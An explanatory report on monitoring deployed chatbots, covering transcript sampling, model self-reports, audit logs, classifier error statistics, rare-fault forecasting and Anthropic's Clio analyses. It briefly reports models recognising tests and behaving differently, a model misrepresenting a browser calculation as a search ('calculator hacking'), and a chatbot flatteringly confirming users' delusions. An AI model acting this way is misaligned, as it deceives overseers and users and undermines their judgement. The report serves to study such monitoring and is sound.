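# Monitoring deployed conversational AI through transcript sampling, model self-reports and audit logs

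## How a chatbot is watched after release

Monitoring a deployed chatbot means measuring how it behaves once real people use it. A chatbot is a product in which a person exchanges messages with a large language model, a program that generates text. The company that makes the model is the provider (OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest), and the organisation that offers it to users in a product is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Whoever is responsible for the chatbot can read a sample of its conversations, have the model report its own problems, or keep records to search later. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that good practice, tested methods and a common vocabulary for monitoring were still at an early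 stage.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot built on a provider's model on its website to answer questions about medicines. About once in 20,000 chats, the chatbot gives a wrong dose, worded as fluently as its correct answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists incorrect medication doses as an example of an "execution error", in which the model understands the task but still gets it wrong.

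### The path of one conversation

When a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much syrup to give a child, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the question. The pharmacy might use this prompt to limit the model to medicines the pharmacy sells and to have it send difficult cases to a pharmacist. OpenAI sorts the messages in a conversation by source: system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the customer, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from other programs, such as a lookup in a database of drug leaflets. Users typically see their own messages, the answers and sometimes the tool messages. Some models also write a hidden chain of thought before answering, and OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of it.

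The transcript, the stored text of a conversation turn by turn, can differ from what the model processed and from what the user read. When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the service drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part. Developers can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. If a pharmacy's website cuts off a long answer and loses the warning at the end, the provider's copy will still contain the warning.

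Automatic checks run while the chatbot generates its answer. Most are classifiers, which are programs (often language models themselves) that label whether a text shows some behaviour. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once beside the conversation, each looking for one kind of harm. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, the safety document for a family of voice models, describes similar checks on both sides of a spoken conversation as it happens. The system can then interrupt the model or play a spoken safety message.

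According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for applications that use its models through its programming interface (API). These logs may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. For consumer chats, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that a chat the user deletes is removed from the company's storage within 30 days. If an automated system has flagged the chat as violating the usage policy, however, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain for five years after the text needed to check them is gone.

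A person usually reads a conversation only after it has been flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for suspected violence. An automated system flags a conversation or an account, and trained reviewers read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. When a monitoring system or the model itself hands a case to a person, this is called escalation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, user reports can also prompt a review, and people can appeal against decisions.

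These arrangements exist largely to catch people who misuse the model. The pharmacy's customer asked a legitimate question and received a polite answer that gave the wrong dose. A classifier for malware or threats would not flag that conversation, and unless somebody has built a check for doses, it will probably pass through every stage unread.

### Who holds the transcript

The provider, the deployer or both may hold the text. Providers often know little about how other companies use their models. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that model developers learn about use only if a deployer monitors it, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on. Deployers can ask the provider to keep nothing. Under zero data retention, an option for approved business customers, OpenAI discards prompts and responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering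 Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company's staff cannot review the content. The only exception in that document is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company must report by law.

Zero data retention limits what a provider can detect. In 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's. Anthropic reasoned that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough. OpenAI conceded much the same point about its existing checks, which judged each interaction separately.

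Both companies then designed similar compromises. The text can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, while automated systems look for patterns across conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version in which the customer's own staff review the flags and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. In OpenAI's version, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. This helps a pharmacy, because its pharmacists are better placed than a provider's reviewers to recognise a wrong dose. But the pharmacy has to assign someone to review the alerts, or the review won't happen.

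OpenAI keeps the logs in its compliance service for enterprise customers for 30 days, and a customer that needs them for longer must download them continuously. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires government agencies to monitor the inputs and outputs of their AI systems for misuse, disclosure of sensitive information and other harm, and to restrict human review to authorised people. Outside researchers mostly have no access. OpenAI acknowledges that, because conversations are private, the most informative evidence about how leading models behave is often available only to the companies that built them.

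### Checks during the chat and checks afterwards

A check made while the customer waits can prevent harm. The pharmacy could compare every dose in an answer with a reference table and hold the answer back if they differ. The check must be fast and use little compute because it runs on every message, and it must rarely hold back a good answer.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns protections against the misuse of models for weapons, notes that offline classifiers, which check conversations afterwards, can outperform real-time ones because they do not face the same limits on delay and computing power. Later checks can also look across many conversations. In a technique that Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an influence campaign whose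 individual messages look innocent. However, by the time a slower model or a pharmacist finds the wrong dose, the customer has read it. The operator can still warn that customer and fix the fault before the next one asks.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Providers test their models before release, often at length. But the tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Test questions also match ordinary use poorly, because testers choose them to provoke failures. Models can often recognise a test, so they may behave differently during one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labelled conventional test material as a test almost every time but labelled real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time.

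The same project shows that a provider can predict misbehaviour much better when it starts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Classifiers counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers, and after release the researchers ran the same count on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. Where the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from a standard set of difficult prompts, collected because they had provoked bad answers before, were correct 54% of the time on the same categories, slightly better than chance.

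Even with the simulation, much still needs to be monitored after release. The simulation's median error was a modest factor of 1.5, but its largest error for the GPT-5.4 model was a factor of 21. This was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later counted 35.2. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million. The main study also left out API traffic, which is where a pharmacy's chatbot would normally run. Rates also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that they often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt complicate that comparison.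 The method also requires stored conversations.

### The three methods

Transcript sampling means selecting some of the stored conversations and having people or classifiers read them. In a random sample, every transcript has a known chance of selection, whatever it contains, so the institution can estimate prevalence, the share of messages, conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs. In a stratified sample, the institution draws separately from groups, such as flagged and unflagged transcripts, and weights the results. Reading only the flagged conversations gives no information about the rest. At the pharmacy, a random sample of a few hundred chats would most likely contain no wrong dose, because the error is so rare. If one did appear, a pharmacist could recognise it even if nobody had suspected a problem.

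A self-report is a statement the model makes to an overseer about its own conduct, doubt or difficulty. The model may make it during the conversation or afterwards. For example, it may signal while answering that it is unsure of a dose and ask for a pharmacist. A confession is a self-report that the model gives after its answer and that training rewards only for honesty. Self-reports can cover every conversation with little human reading. They would alert the pharmacy to a wrong dose if something in the model's processing marked the answer as doubtful, but not if the model was as confident in the wrong number as in a right one.

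An audit log is a record an institution keeps of interactions, and of what people did about them, so that someone else can check it later. It may include transcripts, flags and reviewers' decisions. The pharmacy's log would not alert anyone to the wrong dose, but once a parent complained, staff could use it to find the conversation, see whether a check had run, and search for other customers who had received the same advice.

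The methods also differ in coverage, the share of all conversations that each one reaches. A log may hold every conversation while a reviewer reads one in a thousand, so a company's claim that it "monitors" its chatbot means little unless the company says which method it uses.

### From event to action

Whatever the method, a wrong dose leads to a remedy only if four things happen in order:

1. The event is recorded. Somebody holds the text, in enough detail to show what went wrong.
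2. It is noticed. A sample includes the conversation, a classifier flags it, the model reports it or a customer complains.
3. It is judged correctly. The reader, human or machine, recognises the dose as wrong.
4. It is acted on. Someone with the authority to do so warns the customer, corrects the chatbot or takes it offline.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose the pharmacy records 90% of its wrong doses, notices half of those, judges 80% of the noticed cases correctly and acts on 90% of the ones it judges correctly. It then acts on about 32% of its wrong doses (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Recording every wrong dose would raise that share only to 36%, whereas noticing every recorded case would double it to about 65%.

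The last step, responding to a detected anomaly, gets less attention than it deserves. Rao and colleagues record that one participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The Digital Transformation Agency addresses this gap by requiring agencies to ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene.

### How good is a monitor?

Three numbers measure how well a monitor separates bad conversations from harmless ones. Suppose the pharmacy runs a classifier over 1,000 conversations, 20 of which contain some error about a medicine, a much broader category than wrong doses.

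| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains an error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. A monitor with respectable sensitivity and specificity can thus produce about three false alarms for every real error it flags. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, precision falls further as the error becomes rarer.

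Precision is the easiest of the three to measure, because the pharmacist learns it by reviewing the 65 flagged conversations. Sensitivity is harder to measure, since the four missed errors are among the 935 conversations that the classifier passed as harmless. To measure it, someone also has to read some of those unflagged conversations.

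## What a random sample of transcripts can show

If a provider's chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and gives a wrong medicine dose in 1 of every 100,000, it gives 100 wrong doses a day. Reviewers cannot read 10 million transcripts, so they read a random sample. Statisticians worked out what such samples can show, mostly for medicine and surveys, long before chatbots existed. Reviewers have to decide what to count before they draw the sample.

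### Stating the question

The question "How often does the chatbot give bad advice?" has no single answer until someone decides which conversations count, what makes advice bad and what period to cover. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-part template, SORT: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the harm, defined so that analysts can count it) and the timeframe. Questions then take the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

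The main example from Mengesha and colleagues concerns self-harm. The subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, and the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the system encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, which serves as the denominator. Without it, a rising count of bad responses may only mean that more people use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 4 million exposed conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with bad responses. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while their share of exposed conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

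Those absolute figures are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues worked from public data and took the share of bad responses from tests reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That report warns that OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years, but this is true only if the tests exaggerate every model's failures by about the same factor. A provider with access to the transcripts could avoid the problem by sampling the exposed conversations directly.

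### The chance of seeing a fault

A transcript drawn at random has a probability p of containing the fault and 1 − p of not containing it. If the draws are independent, the chance that n transcripts are all free of the fault is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Wrong doses appear in 1 of every 100,000 transcripts (p = 0.00001), so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one. A team that read 1,000 transcripts every day would take about 100 days on average to find its first wrong dose, and the chatbot would give about 10,000 wrong doses in that time.

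If each of n outputs has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output is close to n × p when n × p is small. This approximation becomes inaccurate as n × p approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

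If a fraction p of transcripts contain a wrong dose, a random sample of n transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which makes n about 3/p. At a rate of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 transcripts, or 10,000 hours of reading at two minutes each. This assumes that the reader recognises every wrong dose. A reader who recognises half of them needs about 600,000 transcripts for the same chance of finding one.

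A narrower question can greatly reduce the number of transcripts to read. Suppose 1% of the conversations, or 100,000 a day, are about medicines, and all the wrong doses occur there. The rate among these conversations is 1 in 1,000, so a random sample of about 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong dose. The provider first needs a reliable way to identify conversations about medicines, because any it misses cannot be sampled.

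### What a clean sample rules out

If 1,000 transcripts contain no wrong dose, the rate could still be well above zero. The same equation, solved for p instead of n, gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with finding nothing. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided that n is above 30.

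If a random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains no wrong doses, the upper limit on their rate is 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At 10 million conversations a day, that limit allows up to 30,000 wrong doses, 300 times the true number. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were 0.3%, about 95 out of 100 such samples would contain at least one wrong dose.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. If only 50 of the 1,000 transcripts are in Spanish, finding no cases among them puts the upper limit on the rate in Spanish conversations at about 6%. The same review notes that the rule can make an effect nobody has seen look more frequent than it is, so 3/n is useful as an upper limit but is a poor estimate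 of the actual rate.

Finding a single case can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a fault look more common than it is. One wrong dose in 1,000 transcripts gives an estimate of 10,000 a day, with a 95% interval from about 250 to 56,000. The true figure of 100 lies outside that interval because the reviewers were lucky to find a case. Measuring a rate takes far more reading than detecting a fault. An estimate accurate to within about 20% requires around 100 cases, and at the true rate reviewers would have to read a whole day's traffic to find that many.

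### Running a classifier over everything

A classifier can read all 10 million conversations. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which would be very good. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong doses, along with 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which is about 10,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations contain a wrong dose. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

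Someone who only wants to know the rate might hope to subtract the false alarms by calculation. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978, for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as classifiers. The flagged share has two sources, true cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

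Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the classifier flags 10,090 conversations, a share of 0.001009. The formula's numerator is about 0.000009 and its denominator is 0.899, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.00001. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in one of them can be much larger than the difference. The table shows what the formula returns when the provider is slightly wrong about its classifier's error rates.

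| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated wrong doses a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 99.90% (correct) | 100 |
| 80% | 99.90% | 113 |
| 90% | 99.91% | 1,212 |
| 90% | 99.89% | −1,012 |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in specificity multiplies it by twelve or makes it negative. No provider is likely to know the specificity that precisely. If the classifier flagged 10 of 10,000 transcripts that people had checked and found harmless, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected estimate would then lie anywhere from below zero to about 5,900 wrong doses a day.

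Calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and estimated its specificity from 94 dissimilar pairs. The model wrongly judged 3 of them (3.2%) similar, so the paper set the corrected prevalence to zero whenever the model judged less than 3.2% of pairs similar. If the dose classifier were tested on only 94 harmless transcripts, it would most likely raise no false alarms, and the formula would then return about 11,200 wrong doses a day.

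The correction works better for common behaviours and accurate classifiers. When the classifier is weak, the correction becomes unstable because its denominator is close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image-sharing platform Pinterest monitors the false-alarm rate at least as closely as the misses, and applies the correction once false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured level.

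### Stratified sampling

Reviewers can remove most of the false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts. About 1 in 112 of these contains a wrong dose, against 1 in 100,000 overall, so reviewers find roughly 900 times as many cases per hour as they would reading transcripts at random. To count the cases that flagging missed as well, they can stratify the sample, reading flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates and weighting each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection.

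Suppose a classifier flags 90 of the 100 transcripts a day that contain a wrong dose, and reviewers read 1 in 10 flagged transcripts and 1 in 10,000 unflagged ones, about 2,000 a day. To estimate the daily total, they count each wrong dose they find as 10 if it was flagged and as 10,000 if it wasn't. On a typical day they find about nine flagged cases and no unflagged ones, so they estimate 90. About once in 1,000 days they also find one of the ten cases the classifier missed, and the estimate jumps to around 10,090. The long-run average is the correct 100, but almost no single day's estimate includes the missed cases.

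For a fault this rare, 1,000 clean unflagged transcripts show only that the classifier misses fewer than about 30,000 cases a day. But reading unflagged transcripts can reveal a classifier that has failed badly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human readers found 23 distinct defects in them. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so no quality problem could trigger it. The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot help in such a case, because with no flags its result is zero or less, whatever the true rate. The conversations came from a program weighted towards complicated orders, so the defect rate in ordinary traffic may well be lower.

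Even a sample designed to find a classifier's misses can contain too few violations to measure its sensitivity precisely. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the sensitivity of classifiers that detect violations in AI test runs. The researchers aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. They wanted 100 confirmed violations in total but had difficulty finding that many, and their sensitivity estimates had wide margins of error.

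Pinterest refines this idea by giving each item its own chance of selection instead of dividing items into two groups. That chance rises with the number of views and with a risk score from a separate model, and a small minimum ensures that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. A language model then labels the sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5%.

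Weighting the sample too heavily toward high scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but weighting by the score's fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did. With the fourth power, a violation with a low score almost never enters the sample, and when it does, it carries a very large weight in the estimate.

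The benefit of stratifying also depends on what the reviewers are measuring. For quality ratings, which every transcript can receive, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that stratifying saves at most 12.9% of the human reviews in its two-group example. The savings are much larger for rare events. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises reviewers to oversample small but critical categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. Reviewers who do this need to apply the weights when they report prevalence, or the crises will look more common than they are.

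### Messages, conversations and users

The same faults produce different rates when measured per conversation, per user or per answer. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 4 million users and contain 100 million answers, and each faulty conversation has one wrong dose.

| Unit | Total in a day | With a wrong dose | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers | 100 million | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
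| Conversations | 10 million | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Users, if each case affects a different person | 4 million | 100 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Users, if five people receive all the wrong doses | 4 million | 5 | 1 in 800,000 |

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures can be right, because a single message with such signs is enough to count a user. If someone sends 200 messages in a week and one shows signs, they count fully toward the user rate, but their other 199 messages lower the message rate. The user rate also tends to rise over longer periods, because each person has more chances to be counted. One reason to choose the unit before counting is that a company could otherwise quote the message rate because it is smaller, or a critic could quote the user rate because it is larger.

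Clustering also affects the margin of error. If reviewers read ten conversations from each of 100 users, they have 1,000 transcripts but less information than 1,000 separate users would give, because one person's conversations resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites a standard formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish for the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

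Here n̄ is the average number of transcripts per user, and ρ measures how alike transcripts from the same user are, from 0 (no more alike than transcripts from different users) to 1 (identical). With n̄ = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 1,000 transcripts then give about as much information as 270 independent ones, the margin of error nearly doubles, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.1% instead of 0.3%.

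How much clustering by user matters depends on how reviewers draw the sample. A thousand conversations picked individually from 10 million will rarely include the same person twice, so the design effect for that day's conversation rate is close to 1. Clustering matters more when reviewers select whole accounts, count several messages from one conversation as separate evidence, or assume that next month will resemble this one. If five people account for all 100 cases, the rate can fall by a fifth when one of them stops using the chatbot. The statistical software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for clustering by repeatedly resampling whole clusters, which here would be users, and measuring how much the result varies. *GYROval* cautions that with fewer than about 50 clusters, standard methods still tend to underestimate the error.

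### Forecasting faults too rare to sample

A stored transcript shows one answer to a question, and the model might have answered differently on another try. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A prompt that the model answered safely in a transcript can therefore still have a small, measurable probability of failure.

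Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that a small sample does not contain. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a set of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate for each one the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
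3. Take the ten highest scores. About 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest of them, and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth.
4. Plot the logarithm of those shares against the scores, fit a straight line, and extend it to the score that 1 prompt in 100,000 would reach.

The line is straight only if the extreme scores follow a pattern that the mathematics of extreme values predicts for many distributions. Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written requests for instructions for 19 dangerous substances, mostly measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to produce the harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They suggest that a provider could track the highest probability during deployment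 to measure how close the model is to failing.

The forecast assumes that the small sample contains the same kinds of prompts as the large one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. The paper explains that this can happen when a dangerous type of prompt is rare. If one prompt in 300 is of an especially dangerous type, a sample of 44 will usually contain none, and the line then describes only the milder prompts. The paper proposes retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

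Angell and colleagues got a more favourable result with a related method. They used a model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, measured the risk posed by 30% of the resulting prompts, and reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request probably fell in both groups, and the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first. A provider faces the harder problem that Schwarzer and Niekum studied, because prompts it has not yet seen may be of a new kind. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low forecast is only weak evidence of safety.

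### Which faults turn up and which stay hidden

Reading a random sample is a good way to find common faults. If the chatbot makes some mistake in 1 of 300 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 96% chance of containing it. The reader does not need to know in advance what to look for. In the coffee-ordering study, human readers identified 30 recurring problems, and the automatic judge had no scoring category for half of them, such as losing track of what was in the customer's cart. A random sample also does not depend on users complaining. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, and a customer who believes a wrong dose has no reason to report it.

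A random sample can easily miss a fault that is concentrated in one deployment, even if the fault is frequent there. Suppose all 100 wrong doses come from one pharmacy's chatbot, which runs on the provider's model and handles 2,000 conversations a day, so one in 20 of its customers gets a wrong dose. A random sample of 1,000 of the provider's 10 million transcripts will usually include none from that pharmacy. If the pharmacy read 100 of its own transcripts, it would have a 99% chance of finding the fault. A provider can get the same benefit by sampling each deployer's transcripts separately, as long as it holds them.

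Harm that builds up across conversations is even harder to detect. If a user becomes steadily more deluded over 200 conversations in two months, and reviewers sample 1 transcript in 10,000, there is about a 2% chance that they read any of those conversations and a 0.02% chance that they read two. A single sampled transcript may also look harmless. OpenAI says that when risks emerge over time, the signals can be subtle and buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Reviewers could instead pick users at random and read everything each one wrote over several weeks, but this would expose far more of those users' private lives.

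## Rates measured in real conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used automated systems to count particular behaviours across their own traffic, and have published the rates. Anthropic has described its method in much more detail, so most of what outsiders can check concerns its chatbot, Claude.

### Counting without reading

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a tool that Anthropic had built to study conversations in bulk. They gave four reasons why so little was publicly known about how people use chatbots. Conversations contain personal and business secrets, reading them can be tedious and distressing, published figures could help competitors, and millions of messages arrive every day. With Clio, a language model does the reading, and analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations. The tool works in four steps:

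1. Extraction. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio computes simple attributes, such as the number of turns, directly.
2. Clustering. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or come from too few accounts.
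3. Summarising. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.
4. Privacy screening. A model checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which concerns ways of extracting private information from such summaries, describes a scale from 1 (names and other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details).

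In 2024, running Clio over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test how well it sorts conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. This test covered only topics, and deciding whether a chatbot flattered someone is harder than deciding whether the conversation was about cooking. High accuracy on topics is therefore little evidence of accuracy in judging behaviour. A separate audit of 5,000 real conversations found no group descriptions that contained private information.

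Clio is poorly suited to finding rare faults. If 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a wrong medicine dose, a sample of a million contains about ten. Clio would probably spread them across groups of ordinary questions about medicines. Even if it put all ten in one group, a minimum group size of 50, the example given in *CLIOPATRA*, would remove that group. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, and they treat its output as leads for further investigation.

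Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the minimum group size and the final privacy screening, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results back to accounts. They found a network of accounts that used Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. To look for errors in their existing classifiers, they also had Claude score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly matched (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Searching unflagged traffic for misses this way takes little effort, but it assumes that Claude's scores are correct.

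Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic reports that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its own researchers revise their questions over several weeks.

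### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to measure how often a conversation with Claude could undermine the user's own judgement, which they call disempowerment. They drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and conversations in which the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion:

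- Reality distortion: the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or invents information.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot. In severe cases the user does so systematically, with statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance".
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner. In severe cases this extends to many decisions across different parts of life.

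These ratings measure the potential for harm. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could lead to harm and looked separately for signs that harm had followed. Anthropic gives these approximate rates per conversation:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
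| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion occurs in 0.076% of conversations, making it the most common kind at that level. When moderate cases are included, action distortion is the most common, with 13,172 conversations compared with 7,200 for reality distortion.

Claude Opus 4.5 also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to the chatbot in about 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in about 1 in 2,500. In about 1 in 3,900, the user treated the chatbot as a supreme authority, for example by submitting completely to its wisdom.

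To understand the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used Clio to group descriptions of the rated conversations. In a typical case of reality distortion, a user voiced a suspicion or made a grand claim about themselves, Claude endorsed it with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the endorsement. Flattering agreement was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. The distortion most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling.

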